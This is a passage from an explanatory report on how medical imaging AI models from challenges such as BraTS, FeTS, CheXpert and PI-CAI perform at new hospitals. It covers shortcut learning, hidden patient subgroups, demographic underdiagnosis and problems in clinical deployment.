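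### Bad outlines and a slow installation

One organiser found the 125 major annotation errors mentioned earlier by checking the 1,201 test cases that 16 institutions could share after the challenge. Some outlines were empty, extremely noisy or badly drawn, and some scans were duplicates or had been prepared incorrectly. In 43 cases, the annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour, probably because blood also looks bright after the contrast injection.

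Removing the 125 cases did not change the results significantly. The organisers suggest this is because the training data contain similar mistakes, which the programs would have learned to repeat.

The organisers also found a quick way to search for bad outlines, which was to sort the cases by the Dice score of the program that had won BraTS 2021. The lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the major errors, or about 68 errors in 240 cases (28%), compared with 6% in the rest. So when a good program scores very low, the reference is fairly often wrong. At institutions that could not share their scans, nobody outside could check whether the program or the reference was wrong. In the cases they could inspect, the organisers confirmed by eye that some failures were real mistakes and not differences of opinion between experts.

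The organisers first tried the test software at a few sites, then had each institution run a reference program on practice cases and on its own data. Setting up all the sites still took several weeks. Some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, the usual software for running sealed programs, so the organisers converted every entry to another format. They solved most problems remotely through log files, emails and video calls, and spent much of the time waiting for replies.

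Computing time was less of a problem. Running all 41 programs on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, one machine would need about 94 days for all 2,625 patients, but the hospitals worked in parallel. Several hospitals reported that some older BraTS entries would not run on their graphics processors. As a result, five institutions tested only some of the programs, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking.

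To take part in FeTS, a hospital needed suitable hardware and staff with time to install research software. Hospitals with old scanners and few staff are less likely to have either, so they were probably underrepresented. If programs do worse at such hospitals, the FeTS results are better than they would be at hospitals in general.

### CheXpert models on another hospital's X-rays

For years, the best evidence that challenge models still work at a new hospital came from CheXpert, even though all its data came from one hospital. CheXpert entrants submitted programs instead of answers, so the organisers could run them on new images. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) did this with the ten best available models from the November 2019 leaderboard, each an ensemble of 8 to 32 networks.

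The models had an average AUC of 0.924 on the CheXpert test set. On 420 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), without any further training, it was 0.897. The team also compared the models with radiologists on the NIH images. For each finding, they set the models' thresholds to give the same specificity as the average radiologist, then compared sensitivities:

| Finding | Specificity | Models' sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
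|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.924 | 0.617 | 0.485 |
| Oedema | 0.925 | 0.712 | 0.710 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.761 |
| Consolidation | 0.935 | 0.443 | 0.456 |

The models were clearly ahead on atelectasis and cardiomegaly, slightly ahead on effusion and about level on the other two. This was a strong result for models trained at a single hospital, but the loss of 0.027 is far larger than the gaps between the leading entries on the leaderboard.

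The team also tested the models on photos of the CheXpert test images, which a doctor took of a computer monitor with an iPhone. The average AUC on the photos was 0.916. To test whether the models could detect tuberculosis, which CheXpert does not label, the team treated each model's probability of consolidation as its probability of tuberculosis. The average AUC was 0.851 on two public collections, one from China and one from the United States.

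In the tuberculosis test, a model's average score over the five CheXpert findings predicted how well it would do (R² of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect prediction), while its score on consolidation alone did not (R² of 0.011). This suggests that the leaderboard's average measured something that carries over to other tasks, though ten models is a small sample.

One weakness of the comparison with radiologists is that its 420 images were not a normal sample of patients. Researchers picked them so that each disease would appear at least 50 times according to the collection's original labels, which came from written reports. A radiologist is more likely to mention an obvious abnormality than a faint one, so the sample probably contained too many easy cases.

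The test set was also small, at 420 images. If 50 of them show a finding, an AUC of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06. The average over five findings and ten models is more precise, but the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance on one finding.

It matters more to a hospital that the team set the thresholds using the correct answers for the NIH images. The test therefore shows that the models ranked NIH patients well, but not that a threshold chosen at Stanford would have worked for those patients.

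The study covered only five findings on previously collected images, so it could not show how the models would perform on patients as they arrive. Rajpurkar and colleagues warn that their results don't guarantee good performance in new clinical settings. They argue that the models relied on signs of disease rather than hospital-specific cues, but the heat maps they used as evidence came from Stanford's baseline model, not from the ten leading entries.

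The same group published a later version in 2021 as *CheXternal*, with eight models and more statistical testing. On the external images, none of the eight did significantly worse than the radiologists and five did significantly better. Performance fell more on the photographs than the preprint had suggested. All eight models did significantly worse on photos than on the original images, and three did significantly worse than the radiologists.

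### How often models lose performance

Systematic reviews show how typical the CheXpert result is. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng collected 83 studies, published between 2015 and early 2021, that had tested 86 algorithms on both internal and external data. They compared the two scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

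| Change on external data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 16 | 19% |
| Loss below 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

The CheXpert models' average loss of 0.027 would put them in the second row, which is better than about half of the algorithms in the review but not unusual. The reviewers looked for study features associated with a larger loss and found none, so a reader can't easily tell from a paper which algorithms will perform about as well at other hospitals.

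Some of the loss may have nothing to do with the change of hospital, because an internal score that was high by chance would probably fall on new patients from the same hospital too. But developers whose model failed elsewhere may not have published the result, in which case the review would understate the loss. The review also covers only developers who ran an external test. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 6% of studies of AI for diagnosing medical images had done so.

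Researchers don't always agree on what counts as an external test. Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm for prostate cancer*, state that none of the more than 30 studies since PROSTATEx, an earlier prostate MRI challenge, used truly external images. This claim seems too strong, since the study of men scanned at two hospitals appeared in 2024.

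*AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, by the developers of a commercial program called Pi, also reports good results across hospitals. The developers trained Pi on PROSTATEx data and scans from five UK hospitals. They then tested it on 252 other patients, scanned at six sites on six machines from two manufacturers, and found that it was not inferior to radiologists. However, they assumed that men with a clear MRI and no biopsy had no cancer, so a tumour the radiologists missed in such a man would have counted as a correct negative reading.

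### A prostate program in 12 countries

The most extensive recent test, SCARLET-1, concerns a program that began as a challenge entry. A system from the company Guerbet won PI-CAI, a challenge on finding prostate cancer on MRI, according to UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025). *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that the best AI had an AUC of 0.91 on the challenge's own test set, from the Netherlands and Norway, compared with 0.86 for a group of radiologists.

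Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) set out their plan for the larger test in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, before the results were known. They updated Guerbet's algorithm and trained it on about 18,400 scans from 26 cities in 14 countries. They then tested it on men from three earlier clinical trials in 20 other cities. The aim was to find clinically significant cancer, meaning Gleason grade group 2 or higher on the five-step scale pathologists use for prostate cancer.

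The team published the results in the journal *Radiology* in October 2026. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, and Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, give these figures:

| Trial | Patients | AUC | Agreement with the final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (diagnosis, 11 countries) | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening, Stockholm) | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% |
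| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening, London area) | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% |

All three AUCs are lower than the 0.91 from the challenge. Both the program and the patients had changed, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much performance dropped because of the move to new hospitals. But the results are good for such varied hospitals, and the team concluded that the program was interchangeable with radiologists.

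The team mainly measured agreement with the diagnosis doctors had reached in routine care, because many of the men never had a biopsy, which doctors rarely take when the MRI looks clear. About 33% of patients in PRIME, 59% in IP1-PROSTAGRAM and 67% in STHLM3-MRI had no biopsy or follow-up result. If the program flagged a man in this group, nobody could check whether he had a cancer that the radiologists had missed, so the team counted a disagreement whether or not he had one.

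Hall reports that the program agreed with the final diagnosis about 15 percentage points more often than unassisted radiologists did in PRIME and IP1-PROSTAGRAM. This is weaker evidence of superiority than it sounds, because the radiologists' figures don't come from reading these patients' scans. Under the protocol of Saha and colleagues, they are estimates based on 62 people who read 400 scans for the earlier PI-CAI study, adjusted for how common cancer was in each trial. The team claims only that the program is comparable to ordinary radiology.

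The two screening trials show why a hospital can't simply adopt a published threshold. At a threshold with 88–90% specificity, the program found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists did in Stockholm but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found a similar number of significant cancers and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%.

The program could produce these opposite results even if it behaved the same way at both hospitals. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of men without significant cancer at each. If radiologists at the first hospital wrongly flag 5%, switching to the program doubles unnecessary biopsies. If those at the second wrongly flag 12%, switching cuts unnecessary biopsies by a sixth. The men were also selected differently. In Stockholm, a blood-based risk score came before the MRI, while in London the MRI was itself a first test.

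### How much individual hospitals varied

According to Yesil, the AUC was below 0.80 at 7 of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 8. ICT&health's *AI spoort prostaatkanker op, prestaties verschillen per ziekenhuis* (2026), a Dutch news report, also emphasises that performance differed between hospitals.

Chance could explain much of this spread. The PRIME patients came from 18 cities, an average of about 26 per city. Suppose every site had 26 patients, 8 of them with significant cancer, and the program's true AUC was 0.86 everywhere. By the standard formula, about a quarter of the sites would have a measured AUC below 0.80, and about a third would have one of 0.90 or more. The observed shares were close to these. The calculation doesn't prove that the program performed equally well at every site, because sites with many more patients would vary less by chance. But the spread alone is weak evidence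 that its performance differed.

The effect of image quality is more convincing because it doesn't depend on results from single small sites. The AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on degraded ones, while age, ethnicity and similar factors changed it by only 0.02 on average. Yesil calls image quality the decisive factor, which goes a little too far, because men who can't lie still or who have a metal hip may get worse scans and also be harder to diagnose for other reasons. The finding is still unusually practical because a hospital can check the quality of its scans before it buys a model.

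A summary can also hide a large drop in performance. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports that ProAI, another prostate program, had an AUC of 0.93 on pooled external tests and 0.92 when used on 1,978 consecutive examinations. On one public collection, its AUC was 0.83. The paper describes these results as evidence that the program's performance generalised, although a loss of 0.10 would put ProAI among the worst quarter of algorithms in Yu and colleagues' review.

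### When pooled training data are enough

Models trained on scans from many hospitals seem to work well at a new hospital that resembles the training hospitals. In FeTS, models trained on 1,251 cases from 23 sites had good median results at most of the new institutions, on a task with fixed inputs and standard preparation. The prostate program, which had a much larger training pool, also did well in three trials that had supplied no training data.

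Neither test proves that pooling was the reason. All the FeTS programs trained on the same pool, so there was no program trained on a single hospital's data to compare them with. The CheXpert models trained only on Stanford's patients, yet they performed just slightly worse on the NIH images. Stanford's X-rays may already contain much of the variety that a pool would supply, because they were taken over 15 years at a big hospital with many machines and many kinds of patient.

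The kinds of scans in a training pool matter more than the number of hospitals that contribute to it. Scans from ten more American hospitals with modern 3-tesla scanners would do little to prepare a program for the thick slices and weaker magnets of the Nigerian centres in BraTS. In Amod and colleagues' study, just 60 African cases greatly improved a program's whole-tumour outlines in African patients, though not its outlines of the inner regions. The FeTS organisers think current programs may need adapting to each institution before hospitals use them widely.

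An average over all test patients can hide a program's poor performance at a single hospital. If a hospital supplies 20 of the 2,625 patients in a test like FeTS and the program's Dice score there is 0.50 instead of 0.90, the overall average falls by only 0.003. Averaging the hospitals' scores instead gives small hospitals more weight, but it can still hide poor results. If 28 hospitals have a score of 0.90 and four have 0.60, the average is 0.86.

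A hospital can't tell from the FeTS challenge results which sites are most like it. The organisers published the scores under code numbers. They also had little information about each site's scanners and patients, so they could not say why some sites did worse. Publishing each site's slice thickness, scanner type and typical tumour size would let other hospitals make the comparison.

Until then, a hospital has to test the program on its own scans. About 100 patients would usually be enough to notice a fall in the average Dice score from 0.90 to 0.80. Rare failures are harder to rule out, because a program that fails on none of 100 patients could still fail on almost 4% of patients in the long run.

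## Shortcuts and patient groups hidden by the average

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Shortcuts also cause errors at the hospital that supplied the training data, but mostly for particular groups of patients, so the average score can stay high.

### How a shortcut forms

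Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. They then take more X-rays to check on the patient, so a hospital's archive contains many images that show both a pneumothorax and a drain.

Suppose an archive has 1,000 X-rays. Of the 100 that show a pneumothorax, 80 also show a drain, and so do 9 of the other 900. A program that only detects drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 99% and an AUC of about 0.90, without using anything in the image that shows whether the lung has collapsed.

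Training pushes a network towards this solution because it adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and a drain is a bright line that is much easier to detect than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Once the network responds to drains, 80 of the 100 cases produce little error, and only the other 20 train it to detect the lung's edge. A test set drawn from the same archive has the same share of drains, so the network scores highly there too. But in an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, a network that detected only drains would find no pneumothoraces.

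### The chest drain case

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found a milder version of this in a real model. The network was trained on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection to reproduce a well-known Stanford model. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

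The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who most needed it because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a drained one is usually harmless.

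The size of the gap is uncertain. If all three AUCs used the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. This doesn't match the reported figure, so the team probably used different negative cases for the two groups. Drains may not explain the whole gap. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the cases without a drain may have been harder to see. Erasing the drains from the images and running the model again would separate the two explanations.

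CheXpert's leaderboard could not have revealed a problem like this, because it did not score pneumothorax and the test set had too few pneumothorax cases to compare those with and without drains.

### When the hospital is the clue

A shortcut doesn't have to be an object in the image. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

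When Zech and colleagues pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai data, a network could do well by working out where an X-ray came from, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. In 73% of random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones gets all of these pairs right. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is then 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked their test cases by hospital alone.

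They also trained a network to tell hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

The pneumonia network trained on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The drop alone doesn't prove that the network used the hospital as a clue, since the patients and the labelling method were also different in Indiana.

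Zech and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on the training hospitals' data rose, but its score in Indiana was significantly lower than its score on that data. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so something peculiar to Mount Sinai's patients can't explain it.

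Pooling data from many hospitals usually helps a model cope with new scanners, but it can create a shortcut if the disease is much more common at some hospitals than at others. Organisers can check for this by calculating the AUC within each hospital separately, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank two patients who both come from it.

A single-hospital dataset such as CheXpert avoids that clue but can contain similar ones. Zech and colleagues' networks could also recognise the department within a hospital. Patients in intensive care are sicker than most and are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so signs of a portable X-ray could raise a model's estimate of disease.

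BraTS also pools scans from different hospitals, but segmentation is less vulnerable to this shortcut, because knowing which hospital a scan came from doesn't show which voxels are tumour. The BraTS tasks with one answer per patient, such as the 2021 task of predicting a chemical change in the tumour's DNA, were more vulnerable to it.

### COVID-19 models

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme case. Many developers needed X-rays of the new disease quickly, so they took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

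DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 from X-rays to see what it had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The second came from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from a regional hospital system and 96,270 negatives from a single hospital in Valencia.

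Models trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish data had a similar drop when tested elsewhere, although the team had expected them to do better because both halves of that data came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then ruled out some other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the cause was not an overly complex model. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check was needed because the positive images from papers probably showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, some of which came from patients diagnosed only by a laboratory test.

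To find out which features the models used, the researchers made heat maps of the parts of each image that most affected the prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the image or the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. The style of this letter varies between hospitals.

A heat map only suggests a cause, so the team tested it by swapping the letters between positive and negative images. A letter in the style common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a letter in the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

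These models were a worst case, and models trained on better data may not be as bad. The leading CheXpert models lost little accuracy on NIH images, which suggests that they didn't rely mainly on clues specific to Stanford's images.

But an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If men were infected more often than women in both places, a model that used sex as a clue would keep part of its accuracy on the external test. A model could use chest drains to detect pneumothorax in the same way, since hospitals everywhere treat the condition with them.

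### How 95% accuracy can hide 60%

A model can also fail on a group of patients without using a shortcut, for example because the group is rare or its disease is hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where one label covers several kinds of case and the model does much worse on some of them.

Suppose a model is right for 95% of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those patients belong to a group in which it is right only 60% of the time:

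| | Patients | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 920 | 30 | 96.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The small group makes up 5% of patients but accounts for 40% of the errors. A leaderboard gives developers little reason to help these patients. Raising accuracy in the group from 60% to 90% would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall score, and so would raising accuracy for everyone else from 96.8% to 98.4%.

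A real model for detecting hip fractures shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided the fractures by type, they found that it detected only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. These made up 6% of the fractures but about 30% of those it missed. The model missed only about four subtle fractures, so its true detection rate for them could be quite different. Still, radiologists are more likely to need help with subtle fractures than with badly displaced ones.

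A model can perform worse on a hidden group without posing much risk to patients. A network that classified bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The labels identified only 60% of the degenerative cases, probably because radiologists often don't mention wear that is normal for the patient's age. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this gap unlikely to harm anyone, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

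### Differences by sex, age, race and insurance

Some patient groups are easier to check because hospitals record them. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied models trained on three large chest X-ray collections, including CheXpert, and on a dataset that combined several sources. They measured underdiagnosis, or how often a model labels a sick patient as healthy. The models consistently underdiagnosed groups that already get worse healthcare, such as women, Black patients and people with low incomes. The study used type of health insurance as a proxy for income.

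Underdiagnosis is worth measuring because a sick patient whom a model labels healthy may wait longer for a doctor to look at the X-ray. But a gap in underdiagnosis between two groups can have several causes, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the models.

Wrong labels can make a model appear to underdiagnose one patient group more than another when it doesn't. Suppose a model misses 20% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones in every group. In one group, all 100 patients labelled as sick are sick, so the model misses 20. In another, 10 of the 100 patients labelled as sick are healthy. The model misses 18 of the 90 sick patients and correctly clears 9 of the 10 healthy ones, so it appears to miss 27. Most labels in these collections were extracted from reports, and such labels sometimes contain these errors.

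Sampling can have a similar effect. If one group sees a doctor earlier, its disease will be milder on average and harder to detect. The model will miss more cases in that group even if it treats equally sick patients from different groups the same way.

Using a single threshold for all patients can also affect groups differently. If a disease is less common in one group, a model may give everyone in that group lower probabilities. It will then miss a larger share of cases in that group but also raise fewer false alarms.

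*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* gives evidence of this last pattern. It uses the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR to examine a model trained on images together with text. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group contains more than 25,000 patients or images, so chance can't explain the gap. Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If the model were simply worse at reading those groups' X-rays, we would expect more of both errors, so the differences seem to come at least partly from the threshold.

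A gap caused by the threshold still harms the patients whose disease the model misses, but a hospital can lower the threshold for that group and accept more false alarms. A model that can't distinguish diseased scans from healthy ones needs better training data. If the labels are wrong, neither change will help, and the first step is to have radiologists relabel a sample from each group.

### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

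Networks can infer a patient's demographic group from a chest X-ray, so they could use the group as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, and whether correcting for the shortcut works outside the training data. The study used six chest X-ray collections from around the world and images of skin and eyes.

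The study found that models used demographic shortcuts. Training methods designed to remove the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on new patients from the original source, but the fairest model on those patients was often not the fairest on data from other sources. Models whose internal features contained less demographic information tended to be fairer on data from new sources.

Such corrections don't always carry over to other hospitals. A developer might equalise the rate of missed disease between older and younger patients at a hospital where the younger ones mostly come for routine checks. At a trauma centre, where younger patients come with injuries, the same adjustment could be too large or too small. A hospital therefore can't rely on fairness figures measured at another hospital, or on a threshold chosen there.

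### Tests that a leaderboard could adopt

The easiest test is to report scores separately for known groups. This only requires extra labels on the test set, which is much smaller than the training set. CheXpert's organisers already had labels for support devices, so they could have published each model's AUC for pleural effusion with and without them. This would have been a rough check for another drain shortcut, because doctors also drain effusions with tubes. Scores by age and sex would be harder to report for most challenges, because organisers often don't report patients' age and sex at all.

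Organisers can also choose test cases so that a suspected clue is equally common among patients with and without the disease. The drain detector had an AUC of 0.90 in the earlier archive, but if half the patients in each group had drains, its AUC would be 0.50, the same as guessing. A balanced test set no longer has a hospital's normal mix of patients, so organisers should report the balanced score beside the ordinary one.

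Altering the images gives more direct evidence of what a model uses. One test is to swap letters in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Another is to cover the lungs; a model that still detects pneumonia must be using something else. Organisers who receive whole programs, as those of CheXpert and BraTS did, could run these tests without the teams' help. Editing can leave traces that also affect a model, so the tests need a control like DeGrave and colleagues' random patches.

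General models that take both text and images can also get clues from the question. If a question describes a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing blood, a model may answer "lung cancer" without using the X-ray. Organisers can check for this by repeating the test without the image or with another patient's image. If the score hardly changes, the test is a poor measure of how well the model reads X-rays.

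Some shortcuts can be found before anyone enters the challenge. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, is related to the Spanish data on which DeGrave and colleagues' models failed. The two results are compatible, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a separate collection, and because a network that checks for sharpness won't detect the style of a letter on the image.

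All these tests require someone to suspect a particular clue or group. Finding unexpected ones is harder. A radiologist can look through a model's errors for a pattern, which is how the chest drain problem was discovered, but may overlook a rare group.

A computer can help find hidden groups by clustering the images according to the features a network calculates just before its answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the images in the first cluster and 84% in the second, so a radiologist comparing them would probably have noticed the difference. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters didn't separate the known groups.

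*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures: training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant differences in how an image was taken, so those differences may be missing from the features even when they affect accuracy. Clustering should therefore work best for a clue that the network relies on heavily, as it seems to have relied on drains.

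Organisers could go further and rank entries by their score in the group where they perform worst. Developers already have training methods for improving that score. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO, which minimises the error in the worst group instead of the average error, as the standard method. Other methods need fewer group labels, for example by giving more weight to cases on which a first model performed poorly.

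Such a ranking is unreliable because small groups have noisy scores. Suppose a model is 95% accurate in each of ten groups, and the test set has 25 patients from each. By chance alone, its score in the worst group will typically be about 88%. An entry could win because it was lucky in one group of 25 people. Organisers would do better to name in advance two or three groups in which a missed diagnosis would be especially harmful, and collect several hundred patients for each. For pneumothorax, the obvious choice is patients who don't have a drain yet.

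## What happens when models join clinical work

The sixth condition is that using the software does some good. Whether it does depends on the hospital steps before and after the one a challenge scores.

### From the order to the follow-up

The table follows a scan through a hospital and shows what a typical challenge settles in advance.

| Step | In a hospital | In a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A doctor decides who needs a scan and why | Organisers have already chosen the patients |
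| Acquisition | A patient may move or be unable to have contrast agent | Nearly all scans are complete |
| Quality check | Staff repeat a poor scan or make do with it | Organisers have often removed unusable scans |
| Routing | A server has to pick the right images and send them to the software | Every program gets the right files in the same format |
| Computation | The output has to arrive before the radiologist finishes | Running time rarely affects the ranking |
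| Reading | A radiologist weighs the output against the patient's history and earlier scans | Nobody reads the output |
| Report and decision | Another doctor acts on the written report | A server compares the output with the reference |
| Follow-up | Later tests may show that the diagnosis was wrong | The reference stays the same |

A hospital that buys a BraTS-style program also needs software to align the images and remove the skull from them, which the BraTS organisers do for entrants. Errors in removing the skull can spoil the tumour outline, however good the program is. If five automatic steps in a row each work for 98% of patients, and the failures are independent, all five work for only about 90%.

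Computing time also matters more in a hospital than on a benchmark. The leading CheXpert ensembles ran 8 to 32 networks per X-ray, which is practical for a small test set, but an emergency department may need an answer within minutes on the hardware it already has.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening program in Thailand is the best-known example of trouble at the early steps. It screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, who typically replied in one to two weeks. Google's program could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

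*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had already compared the program's accuracy with that of human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. The study used only gradable images, meaning those clear enough to assess, so it excluded the unclear images that later caused the most trouble.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The fieldwork took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The developers had designed the system to reject images below a certain quality, to reduce the risk of wrong results. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review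 reported in April 2020 that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the program rejected images they thought looked healthy, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures. The program also ran on remote servers, so slow internet delayed screening. One nurse described screening only 10 patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

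Suppose a program is right for 95% of the patients it assesses but rejects the images of one patient in five. Only 76% of all patients then get a correct result. Rejecting a blurred image is better than guessing, and a person might not be able to read it either. But an accuracy figure that leaves out the rejected images does not reflect how rejection affects those patients.

Google and its Thai partners were running a prospective study of the program's accuracy at the same time. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The program found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, at almost the same specificity (95.4% and 95.5%).

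The program therefore remained accurate in ordinary clinics, despite the practical problems. But 31.5% of patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image, so some of them may have travelled only because of a bad photograph. The study also had no comparison group screened without the program, so it can't show whether more people kept their sight.

### Radiologists with a CheXpert model

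Even if every image arrives on time and in good condition, radiologists still have to use the model's output well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a model trained on CheXpert. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and had them read chest X-rays of 324 former Stanford patients.

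The radiologists read some X-rays with the model's probabilities and some without. For some of each, they also had the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. One group of 33 read each of their cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would remember less. Before starting, every radiologist saw 50 examples of the model's output. The reference was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who had the clinical history.

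The two broad findings in the main analysis are airspace opacity (a shadow where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart or the central chest. The model was more accurate on these than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

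Radiologists improved when the model gave a finding a probability near zero but got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects partly cancel out in the average.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

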